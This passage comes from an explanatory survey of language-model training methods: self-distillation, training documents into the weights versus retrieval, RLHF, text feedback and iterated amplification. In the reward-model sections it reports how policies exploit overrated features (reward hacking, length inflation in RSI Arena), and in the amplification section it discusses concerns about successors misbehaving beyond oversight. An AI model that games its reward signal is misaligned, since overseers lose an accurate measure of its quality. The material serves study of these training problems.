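where θ_S stands for the student's weights and ρ is slightly below 1. With ρ = 0.99, the teacher moves a hundredth of the way towards the student at each step, so a brief lurch in the student barely reaches it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports that this worked better than either extreme, and that the frozen teacher was stable but held the student back. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless chose a frozen teacher for its stability. The length of training may explain part of the difference, since their runs lasted only 100 steps.

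Slow averaging still passes some of the student's drift to the teacher at every step. Robert and Qader describe an alternative by Guo and colleagues, who keep the teacher frozen and replace it only after the student has measurably improved. The collapses in this line of work appear after several hundred steps, so an unstable set-up can look sound in a short trial.

### How much to show the teacher

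A worked solution gives the teacher the most information, but it isn't necessarily the best thing to show it. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the OPSD procedure and changed only the teacher's context. A larger model rewrote each solution as a named strategy, a way of framing the problem without choosing a method, or just a category. The table gives average accuracy on three maths competitions, using the best checkpoint for each competition separately.

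| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |
| No training (original) | – | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |

The full solution was best for the smallest model, and a short hint was best for the other two. The margins were small, but when Tian and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the framing and category hints still had an average advantage at 4 and 8 billion parameters. The full solution also moved the teacher furthest from the untrained student at every size, so a large initial divergence does not predict how much the student will gain.

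A label of about eighteen tokens that names only the type of problem works almost as well as a complete derivation. One possible reason is that the teacher and student also used different modes. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, and following Zhao and colleagues, the student drafted in the direct mode while the teacher scored in the reasoning mode. Some of what the student absorbed may therefore be the reasoning mode.

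Other researchers have varied the amount of help. Robert and Qader describe a method called AR-OPD that combines a teacher who sees half of a solution with one who sees all of it:

q = p_half + 0.6 · (p_full − p_half).

If the half-informed teacher gives the correct next number a probability of 0.3 and the fully informed one gives it 0.9, the student's target is 0.66. This moves the student towards the answer without requiring it to match a certainty it has no grounds for. Another method, ATESD, adjusts how much of the solution is visible during training, showing more when the student stalls. It gained between 0.95 and 2.33 points.

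A hint does not help when a problem is too hard for the model. Zhao and colleagues note that if the model cannot follow the solution, the student learns nothing useful from the model's scores, and they suggest moving from easier problems to harder ones.

### Which tokens to weight

The basic loss weights every token equally, although many tokens have little to do with the task. In Zhao and colleagues' smallest model, the average divergence was 0.85 on words of style and connection, such as "so" and "wait", and 0.14 on mathematical terms. Without an adjustment to the loss, training would mostly teach the student to imitate the teacher's style.

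Their remedy is to cap the term that each vocabulary entry adds to the loss, which kept the smallest model's accuracy from collapsing. But a capped term is a constant, so it no longer pushes the student. In the "percent" example, a cap of 0.5 would apply to the term of 0.78 and remove the push towards "percent", and the remaining terms would slightly lower its logit. That may be acceptable when style is noise, but the magazine is trying to teach style, so it should leave the cap off or set it high.

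A token's position in the student's draft also matters. Zhao and colleagues lengthened the drafts from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and found no consistent gain. They think the early tokens matter more, because later tokens in a long draft can be predicted from the draft itself, whether or not the teacher has the solution in its prompt. The early tokens can also teach the student unwanted phrases. SDFT students sometimes began with "Based on the text…" when they had no text, because they had learned the phrase from a teacher that did. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this without reducing accuracy.

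Weighting tokens more selectively looks promising but is hard to do. Armandpour and colleagues, whose analysis Robert and Qader summarise, estimated that only about half of all tokens push the student towards a correct answer, and that training on those alone would make the signal ten to fifteen times stronger. But they identified the useful tokens from the outcome of each attempt, and no method yet identifies them reliably during training.

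### Signs of trouble during training

Because the loss measures agreement with the teacher and not success at the task, each of the common failures needs its own check.

Loss of diversity is easy to miss because average accuracy may rise. In an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues that Robert and Qader report, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4%, but its pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of sixteen attempts, fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of its less common ways of reaching an answer. Entropy did not reveal this loss, since the model's token probabilities were more spread out than those of a GRPO-trained model that solved problems in more varied ways. Developers therefore need to track pass@k at several values of k.

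SDFT did not show this loss, and its gains held for up to 128 attempts. The source of the examples may explain the difference. SDFT used expert answers, while Nicolicioiu and colleagues used the student's own correct answers, so common approaches appeared most often and rare ones received little support. The tasks and models also differed, but deliberately choosing varied examples is still sensible when they come from the student.

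Ordinary fine-tuning on terse answers directly shortens a model's reasoning, which shows up as a drop in average answer length. In the SDFT experiments, fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, on medical answers without reasoning made its answers much shorter and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT on the same data instead raised accuracy to 43.7%, because the teacher still reasoned in the model's usual way after seeing the short answer.

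A teacher that is given the answer can discourage a student from reconsidering its work. Suppose a student gives "wait" a probability of 0.10 at some point in a solution, and the teacher, which has the answer, gives it 0.02. Training lowers the student's probability whether or not the draft contains a mistake. The student then learns to write confidently without the information that made the teacher confident. Developers can check for this by counting words such as "wait" and "maybe" in the drafts, and by testing on unfamiliar kinds of problems, where Kim and colleagues found the damage.

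The harm depends on the model and on how long it can reason. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues saw relative losses of up to 17% in models trained to reason at length, while the same information helped ordinary instruction-following models. Full worked examples gave the best results when answers had to be short, but the effect reversed as the length limit grew, so a test with a tight limit can hide the problem. One proposed correction, Purified OPSD, gives a second teacher the answer without the problem. That teacher's predictions show what comes from the answer alone, and the method removes this part from the training signal.

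### What the training costs

OPSD's most quoted advantage is that it generates little text. With GRPO, the model generated eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem, while with OPSD it generated one draft of at most 1,024, up to 125 times fewer tokens. But OPSD also requires computation to process every draft as both teacher and student. Robert and Qader cite a measurement for Qwen3-8B on eight H100 processors in which, at an equalised budget, a step took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 with GRPO. At those speeds, OPSD can save time only by needing fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues trained for 100 steps with OPSD and 500 with GRPO.

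On-policy training takes more computation and time than ordinary fine-tuning because the student must write new drafts throughout. SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long. Memory is also a constraint. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 entries, so the full probabilities for one 1,024-token draft come to more than 150 million numbers for each of the two roles. Keeping only 256 entries per position, as OPCD does, cuts this to about 260,000.

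The magazine pays these costs each time it trains the model, but afterwards it no longer has to include the guide in every request. If the guide is long and seldom changes, and the system handles many requests, the savings can quickly cover the cost of training.

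## Moving documents and retrieved facts into the weights

Unlike a style guide, which changes how a model writes, a document mostly supplies facts. Suppose the magazine keeps a file of company profiles, and one contains the sentence "The founder of Northgate Foods is Marta Ruiz". The usual way to use such a file is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds the relevant text for each request and pastes it into the prompt. With the profile in its prompt, the model can answer both who founded Northgate Foods and which company Ruiz founded. If the magazine fine-tunes the model on the profiles instead, the model may be able to answer only the first question.

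Researchers call a test open-book when the prompt includes the document and closed-book when it doesn't. They give the original model the open-book test and its successor the closed-book test.

### Why training on the text alone falls short

Fine-tuning on the Northgate sentence raises the probability of "Marta Ruiz" after "The founder of Northgate Foods is". It does little to raise the probability of "Northgate Foods" after "Marta Ruiz founded", because the model never has to predict the company from the founder during training. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both names and connect them in either direction.

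Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on matched data, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the training text always put the name before the description. The test gave the description and offered four names. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names it had been trained to produce after other descriptions.

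The model has similar trouble with facts it must combine. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. The nonsense words keep the model from relying on what it already knows. The model drew some correct conclusions after fine-tuning on such pairs, but many more when the pairs were in the prompt instead.

Isolated facts seem to be the hardest to absorb. Lampinen and colleagues also built a set of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with nonsense names. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also draw on related facts. A model that has read "eagles have wings" has some reason to link eagles with birds, whichever direction the training text stated the link in. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, neither method did well on questions about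 it.

A model may also recognise a fact that it cannot produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each of 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm these facts before they could supply them. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not reveal this gap. A developer therefore has to ask the model to supply the fact, because a yes-or-no quiz will overstate what it has absorbed.

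### Rewriting the document before training

If a model can draw conclusions from a document in its prompt, it can write those conclusions down, and they can serve as training text. The procedure that Lampinen and colleagues used goes roughly as follows:

1. For each sentence, have the model write rephrasings and reversals, such as "Marta Ruiz founded Northgate Foods".
2. Put the whole collection in the prompt, pick one document, and have the model write out what follows from that document and the others together.
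3. Split the results into separate training examples, one sentence each.
4. Fine-tune on the original text and the additions.

Step 3 matters because when a fact appears twice in a passage, the model can easily predict the second statement and so learns little from it. With these additions, fine-tuning did about as well on the celebrity reversals as putting the dataset in the prompt.

Synthetic continued pretraining, a method by Zitong Yang, Band and colleagues, applies the same idea to names and concepts. Continued pretraining is further training on plain text. A language model picks out the people, organisations and ideas in a set of documents and writes new text about the links between them. Lampinen and colleagues note that rearranging the material this way also improved later performance.

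The tests on new facts in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* show how much the form of the training text matters. The researchers collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on 2025 natural disasters, which Qwen2.5-7B had never seen, and generated questions and answers totaling about five times the length of the articles. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depend on the articles without referring to them. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

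| | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original alone | 0 | 0 |
| Original with the right article (aided original) | 91 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation (SDFT) | 89 | 98 |

Training on the articles achieved very little. That model reached 37% under looser marking, which accepted incomplete answers if they contained no errors, so it had picked up fragments. Under strict marking, ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers scored 71 points higher than training on the articles. Self-distillation added another 9 points, finishing 2 points below the open-book score.

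### Letting the model write its own training data

Some rewritings teach better than others, and a model can learn which. SEAL, the method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced, works like this:

1. Give the model a passage and have it write five different lists of implications.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy on each list. SEAL uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others alone.
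3. Remove the passage and quiz each copy on it.
4. Keep the list whose copy scored best.
5. After 50 passages, fine-tune the model on the 50 winning lists, so that it writes more lists like them, and repeat.

The team ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The table gives closed-book accuracy, first with a fresh copy for each passage and then with one model for all 200.

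| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None (original alone) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the original's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL leads the much larger GPT-4.1 by about seven questions in the first column, which is too few to mean much. Its lead in the second column is more convincing.

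A better prompt raised accuracy as much as the two rounds of training did. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, accuracy reached 49.4%, and two rounds of SEAL then raised it to 55.6%. They report that SEAL adds roughly 6 to 11 points whatever the prompt, but it added only 2.5 when the prompt asked for a long list of implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model also writes the prompt template.

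Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the original model could understand when they were in its prompt, but they don't report its score under that condition, so the share of the gain from having the passage that SEAL absorbed is unknown. Even the best version answered more than 40% of the questions wrong. Each round also takes 750 runs of fine-tuning and testing, or about six hours on two H100 processors. It also needs a set of questions and answers for every training passage.

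### Distilling from a better-informed copy

SDFT's higher scores come at a price, since it takes about four times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning.

Part of that time is wasted, according to *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*. Suppose a question is about a company's marketing team, and the student starts with "The marketing team is responsible for". The teacher would have named the team's leader, but when it has to continue the student's vague opening, it also predicts something vague, and the student learns little from the rest of the draft. On questions about one Wikipedia article, the average divergence between teacher and student fell from 1.5–2.0 near the start of the student's drafts to about 0.5 by the 75th token.

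Speculative self-distillation (SSD) lets the teacher step in at such points. The student writes by default, and at each token the program compares the teacher's distribution p with the student's q, usually by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token is zero when they match and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. If it passes a threshold, the teacher writes the token. Otherwise, the student does. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the teacher gives 0.9 to "led" and 0.1 to "responsible". If the student gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.10 and the student writes the token. If the student gives 0.1 to "led" and 0.9 to "responsible", the divergence is 0.37 and the teacher writes it. The loss covers every token, whoever wrote it. In training on a fictional company's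 memo, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early on and between 1% and 5% by the end.

The researchers compared SSD with on-policy self-distillation on the memo, the Wikipedia article and a set of chemistry questions. SSD trained on 48% fewer tokens for the memo, 38% fewer for the article and 69% fewer for the chemistry questions. Its accuracy was 1.35 points lower on the memo and almost identical on the other two. On chemistry, SSD took 130 minutes to train and the on-policy method took 414. But SSD used two processors and the on-policy method used one, so the saving in processor time was closer to 37% than to the reported 69%.

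SSD gave its teacher each question with its correct answer, but never the document. SSD therefore depends on someone having already turned the document into questions and answers, more than a thousand of them for the memo alone.

### Damage to older knowledge

New training can overwrite what a model could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues had one model absorb a series of passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Davidson and colleagues found that further training on unrelated facts sharply reduced their models' ability to produce the invented facts, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly. If the magazine adds new profiles every month, the model may lose the ability to produce last month's facts but still pass a yes-or-no test on them.

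The SSD researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, then measured the damage to its general abilities with six tests. One of them, IFEval, checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| | Chemistry | Average of six general tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 66.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | 65.0 | 59.3 | 47.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 71.0 | 61.5 | 49.5 |
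| SSD | 73.5 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

SSD did the least damage, but nearly all of its advantage over the on-policy method comes from IFEval. SSD also used a lower learning rate, which makes the weight changes at each step smaller and could by itself reduce forgetting. With the newer Qwen3-4B, none of the methods did much damage.

Self-distillation doesn't reliably protect older abilities either. The SDFT researchers reported no significant loss, but *iSDFT* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.2 to 28.5 after SDFT training on science. Across six general tests, the average score fell 5.0 points after SDFT training on science and 4.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on tool use, SDFT had the smaller loss, 2.6 points compared with 4.7. These experiments taught skills rather than documents, so a developer training a model on documents should run general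 tests before and after.

### Storing the document in a trained cache

One way to avoid this damage is to leave the weights unchanged. When a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers for each token and stores them in a cache that it uses as it writes. A long document needs a large cache. Cartridges, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, trains a smaller cache for a particular document, using answers that the model gave with the document in its prompt.

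Loading a cartridge doesn't change the weights, so it cannot erase older knowledge, and the magazine can remove a document by deleting its cartridge file. But the system has to select and load the right cartridge for each request. In the terms used here, the model has not absorbed the document, and the cartridge is a more compact outside source. A LoRA adapter can also be removed if the developer stores it separately and doesn't merge it into the main weights.

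### When closed-book beats open-book

A closed-book model has little room to outperform a model that has the right article in its prompt and a direct question to answer. On the disaster articles, SDFT scored 89, close to the open-book score of 91. That comparison assumed a search program that always found the right article. If the program found it nine times in ten, and the model always failed without it, the open-book score would drop to about 82, below SDFT's.

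On several parts of the nonsense-category test, Lampinen and colleagues did find that the successor fine-tuned on the rewritten articles outperformed the original with the articles in its prompt. The rewriting added no outside information, but it spelled out conclusions that the aided original had to draw while answering. The aided original also had to handle a very long prompt full of unfamiliar words and saw only a random eighth of the articles, which favors the successor even though the articles overlapped.

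The margin was largest on the chemistry questions. SSD brought Qwen3-14B to 75.5% closed-book, while the original scored 45.2% alone and 58.4% with four similar solved questions in its prompt. The successor had trained on 2,674 solved questions, so it had much more help than the original had from those four. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the margin was only 0.4 points. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that absorption is better than retrieval in general, because the search program supplied solved questions, not source documents.

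### What to absorb and what to keep outside

As with a style guide, the best facts to train into the weights are those that stay the same and that many requests depend on. A fact that comes up often is also easier to write about in many ways. Rare facts are harder to train in. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on public records from 2002 to 2024, and neither model reliably recalled the winning lottery numbers for any year, which few texts repeat.

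Facts that change should stay in the document store. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one, because it was not labeled wrong in any training text. If Northgate Foods changes its chief executive, a retrained model might use the new name in its own drafts but still approve a reporter's draft that gives the old one.

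Anything the magazine must cite also belongs outside the weights, because an answer from the weights comes with no passage for an editor to check. So does anything it may have to delete, because it can remove a file from a document store in seconds, but the only sure way to remove a fact from the weights is to go back to a version of the model that never trained on it.

A single profile may need to be split between training and retrieval. The magazine could train the model on the company's founder and founding year, and leave the share price, the current chief executive and any disputed allegation for retrieval.

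## Learning from human feedback

Unlike a style guide or company profile, which exists before the model writes anything, an editor responds to a particular draft and can object to something that nobody thought to write a rule about. The editor cannot read every draft, so the magazine would like the model to retain what it learns from those objections.

### What a person's comments add

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, measured this kind of help on programming problems. They asked 16 programmers what was wrong with 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, and collected two explanations per program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each of these explanations and from each of its own. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed.

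| Who explained the fault | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| Programmers | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.7 | 52.6 |

GPT-4 got a second try in both rows, so the difference comes from the explanations. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7. The programmers hardly ever supplied code GPT-4 could have copied.

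Models newer than GPT-4 still benefit from outside feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints from real conversations and had models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. These gaps are rough estimates because a language model did the scoring, and it agreed only weakly with a human check on this data. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, reports that outside criticism raised the repair rate of a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, from 45% to 93%, though the critic was a program sold by the author's company.

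Feedback that applies to only one user should stay in the conversation rather than be trained into the model's weights. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded such remarks, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Their filter kept just under half of the feedback.

People can also take over the work from an agent. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, this raised one model's success rate on a group of tasks from 6.7% to 66.7%. Letting the agents ask for help helped much less, because they seldom asked. This kind of help therefore needs a person watching, which is a good reason to try to build the guidance into the model.

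### Comparisons and reward models

Choosing the better of two drafts takes an editor less effort than writing a comment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into training:

1. The model writes two drafts for the same request, and a person picks one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each draft a score r that predicts these choices.
3. The first model, called the policy, writes new drafts. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring drafts more likely.

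The usual formula for step 2 is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If draft A scores 1.2 and draft B scores 0.2, the reward model expects the editor to choose A 73% of the time. If the editor chooses B, training narrows the gap. Step 3 then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where x is the request, y the draft, π the policy and π₀ the policy before this step. The second term penalises the policy for moving far from where it started.

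The reward model learns the person's judgement, and the policy then learns it from the reward model. This lets a limited number of human choices guide training on any number of new drafts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They had also trained their model on answers written by people, so learning from comparisons explains only part of the result.

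A comparison between two drafts provides at most one bit of information. It provides less if the outcome was predictable, about 0.47 bits on average when the reward model already gave one draft a 90% chance of winning. Ranking four drafts can provide up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders.

An editor's choice does not show whether the winning draft had a better opening or merely lacked a factual error, so the reward model has to infer the reasons from many choices. The reward model also averages over editors. If half of them like short items and half like long ones, and nothing in the request shows who will judge, it learns a compromise, just as a student does when context is hidden from it.

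### When the policy exploits the reward model

A reward model learns from a sample of drafts, and it overrates some drafts unlike those in the sample. Reinforcement learning tends to find the overrated drafts. If the magazine's reward model has learned that editors like quotations, for example, every item may soon have five. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model playing the part of the person. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score as the true one. The true score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. They fitted these curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

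- Best-of-n, which writes n drafts and keeps the highest-scoring: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β (unrelated to the penalty above) sets how strongly overrating lowers it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 drafts per request. At 22,000 drafts, d reaches 3 and the true score drops to 0.75, so the magazine would pay for far more drafts and get worse items.

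Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The experiment left out human inconsistency, because it replaced the person with a model that always applied the same standard.

Later work has reduced the decline but not removed it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, scored each draft with several reward models and combined the scores cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest. This nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that these models can share the same mistakes, which the policy can still exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall when the policy is trained directly on comparisons, with no separate reward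 model.

Real votes can also push a model towards superficial features. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model, then gave each agent people's votes on its model and three more days. After adjustment for answer length and formatting, eight of the ten models came closer to an NVIDIA reference model. One model's expected share of votes against the reference rose from 23% to 45%, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Scores on capability benchmarks barely changed, and another model's score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The extra training time could explain some of these changes, but the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes in the first round, so length was an obvious feature for the agents to copy.

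Using a general-purpose language model as the judge creates a different problem, because the model can be less accurate on errors it needs feedback to fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had Qwen3-8B revise them. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a revision that fixed the error and one that didn't. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% for errors it could fix only with feedback. A reward based on its verdicts would therefore be least reliable for the errors where human feedback helps most.

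Users' passing reactions are even easier to collect, but also easier to misread. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated a small shopping agent that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model, judging from users' reactions, thought they were happy with. One version of this judge mistook polite thanks after a failure for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. A stricter version ignored reactions without a clear verdict. It kept performance in four of five runs close to that of training on true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of an agent that judged itself.

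In another of Kongsilp's tests, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judging model interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Interpreting reactions more accurately cannot fix this, because the customers did not know whether the agent had succeeded.

### Written comments

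A comment can carry far more than one bit of information. Suppose an editor writes that the fifth of sixteen sentences gives the wrong year, and supplies the right one. Identifying the sentence carries up to 4 bits, and picking one year out of a hundred carries nearly 7 more. But most of this information applies only to that draft. The model can reuse the habit behind the correction, such as checking years against the source, but the comment may not mention it.

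In the simplest method, a person comments on the model's draft, the model uses the comment to write several revisions, and the model is then fine-tuned to produce the best revision from the request alone. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to GPT-3 with only 100 human-written comments and reports that the model's summaries reached roughly human level.

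This method discards every revision that isn't good enough. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also learn from the failures:

1. The model writes several first answers to a request x.
2. A commenter criticises each, and the model writes a revision y.
3. A scorer gives every first answer and every revision a reward R.
4. Training changes the probability of each revision given x alone, in proportion to A = R(x, y) − b, where b is the average reward of the first answers.

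The choice of the baseline b affects whether the model learns from successful revisions. Suppose one of four first answers is correct, and all four revisions are correct. Reinforcement learning usually compares answers with others from the same round, so each revision would score 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing, even though the comments had worked as well as possible. If b is the average for the first answers instead, each revision scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

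In a second method, Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning and also trained the model to predict the comment on its own first answer. The table gives scores from tests in which the model received no comments. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and LitBench tests story writing.

| Task | Original | GRPO, no comments | Learning from revisions | Predicting comments |
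|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, % | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path, % | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, % | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench, out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Comments helped most when the test closely resembled the training. Seeing comments during training was not enough, since a version of GRPO that rewarded both the first answer and the revision, but never trained the model to give the revision unprompted, reached only 35.2% on Knights and Knaves. Replacing the comments with just "correct" or "incorrect" also gave worse results.

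The comments in these experiments came from Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times the size of the student, so some of the gain may be ordinary teaching by a stronger model. People's comments might also be less consistent than the model's. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines the two ideas for agents by training the student to predict the feedback while a self-teacher that has seen the feedback scores the student's actions.

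The model can also write the comment itself. Light and colleagues trained a small model on its own explanations of 767 programming tasks, which raised its score on a separate set of 500 tasks from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO reached 48.0%, or six fewer tasks, but took much longer to train. No person commented on any attempt, but the researchers could still steer the result by changing what they asked the model. When they asked how a successful attempt could have been more direct, later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens.

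### Written principles

A comment concerns one draft, but a principle such as "don't help anyone break the law" concerns all of them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a short list of principles in place of human judgements about harmful answers:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of a principle, and revises it.
2. The researchers fine-tune the model on the revisions, leaving out the principle and the criticism.
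3. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model that sees a principle chooses the less harmful one.
4. These choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, aims to have the model remember the rules as well as follow them. The model is first given a written safety policy and reasons about which parts apply to the request. A judge that also has the policy filters the results. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to recall the relevant rule before answering. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, during which the judge still has access to the policy.

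A principle doesn't supply a fixed amount of information per judgement, because one sentence can settle thousands of cases. This works only because the model has already learned a great deal about what "harmful" means. But the author's own reading of the words is lost. If the magazine's principle is "be fair to companies", the model applies its own interpretation of "fair" throughout the training data, then learns that interpretation from the data. An editor who checks only the principle will not see a misreading, so someone still needs to check a sample of the judgements.

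### Iterated amplification

All of these methods need a person who can recognise a good answer, or at least describe one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to go further by strengthening the supervisor. (Other researchers have instead tested how much a strong student can learn from a weak one.) Their method, iterated amplification, goes like this:

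1. A person receives a question too hard to answer alone, such as whether a long investigation treats a company fairly.
2. The person splits it into easier questions, such as whether each allegation matches its source and whether the company had a chance to reply.
3. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers.
4. The next model learns to give the combined answer directly, without the person or the copies.
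5. The cycle repeats with copies of the new model, so the person can take on harder questions.

With H for the person and M_n for the model after n cycles, the aim is

M_(n+1) ≈ H working with many copies of M_n.

Each successor model learns to do what the whole team that trained it could do. To save people's time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits and combines questions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned them only a little more slowly than one trained on the correct answers. But a simple program split up the questions, and these tasks have known solutions in small steps. The experiment supports the training cycle but doesn't show whether people can split up the questions that matter.

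Some questions may not split well, because the answer depends on connections between the parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise passages of a book, then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. Readers who knew the book rated about 5% of the final summaries as highly as an average human summary. Splitting the task made supervision possible, but the summaries usually lost some of the connections between passages. A defender of amplification can reply that the split needn't be so rigid, since a person can ask follow-up questions and go back to the text.

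Errors can also build up. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers, each 99% reliable, all of them will be right only 37% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 97%, if the mistakes are independent. That condition is hard to meet with copies of a single model, which are likely to make the same mistakes. Varying the wording or method of each attempt may help, though it can't correct a falsehood that all the copies have learned.

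The method also assumes that a successor trained to match the team's answers will behave as the team would on new questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in 2018 that training a system to do what is wanted does not ensure that it does only that. Christiano's answer is that the person checking each successor has many copies of the previous model to help, and so should be able to understand the successor well enough to catch unwanted behaviour. This requires each successor to be only a small step beyond the previous model, and the previous model to be trustworthy enough to help.

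## Learning from verifiers

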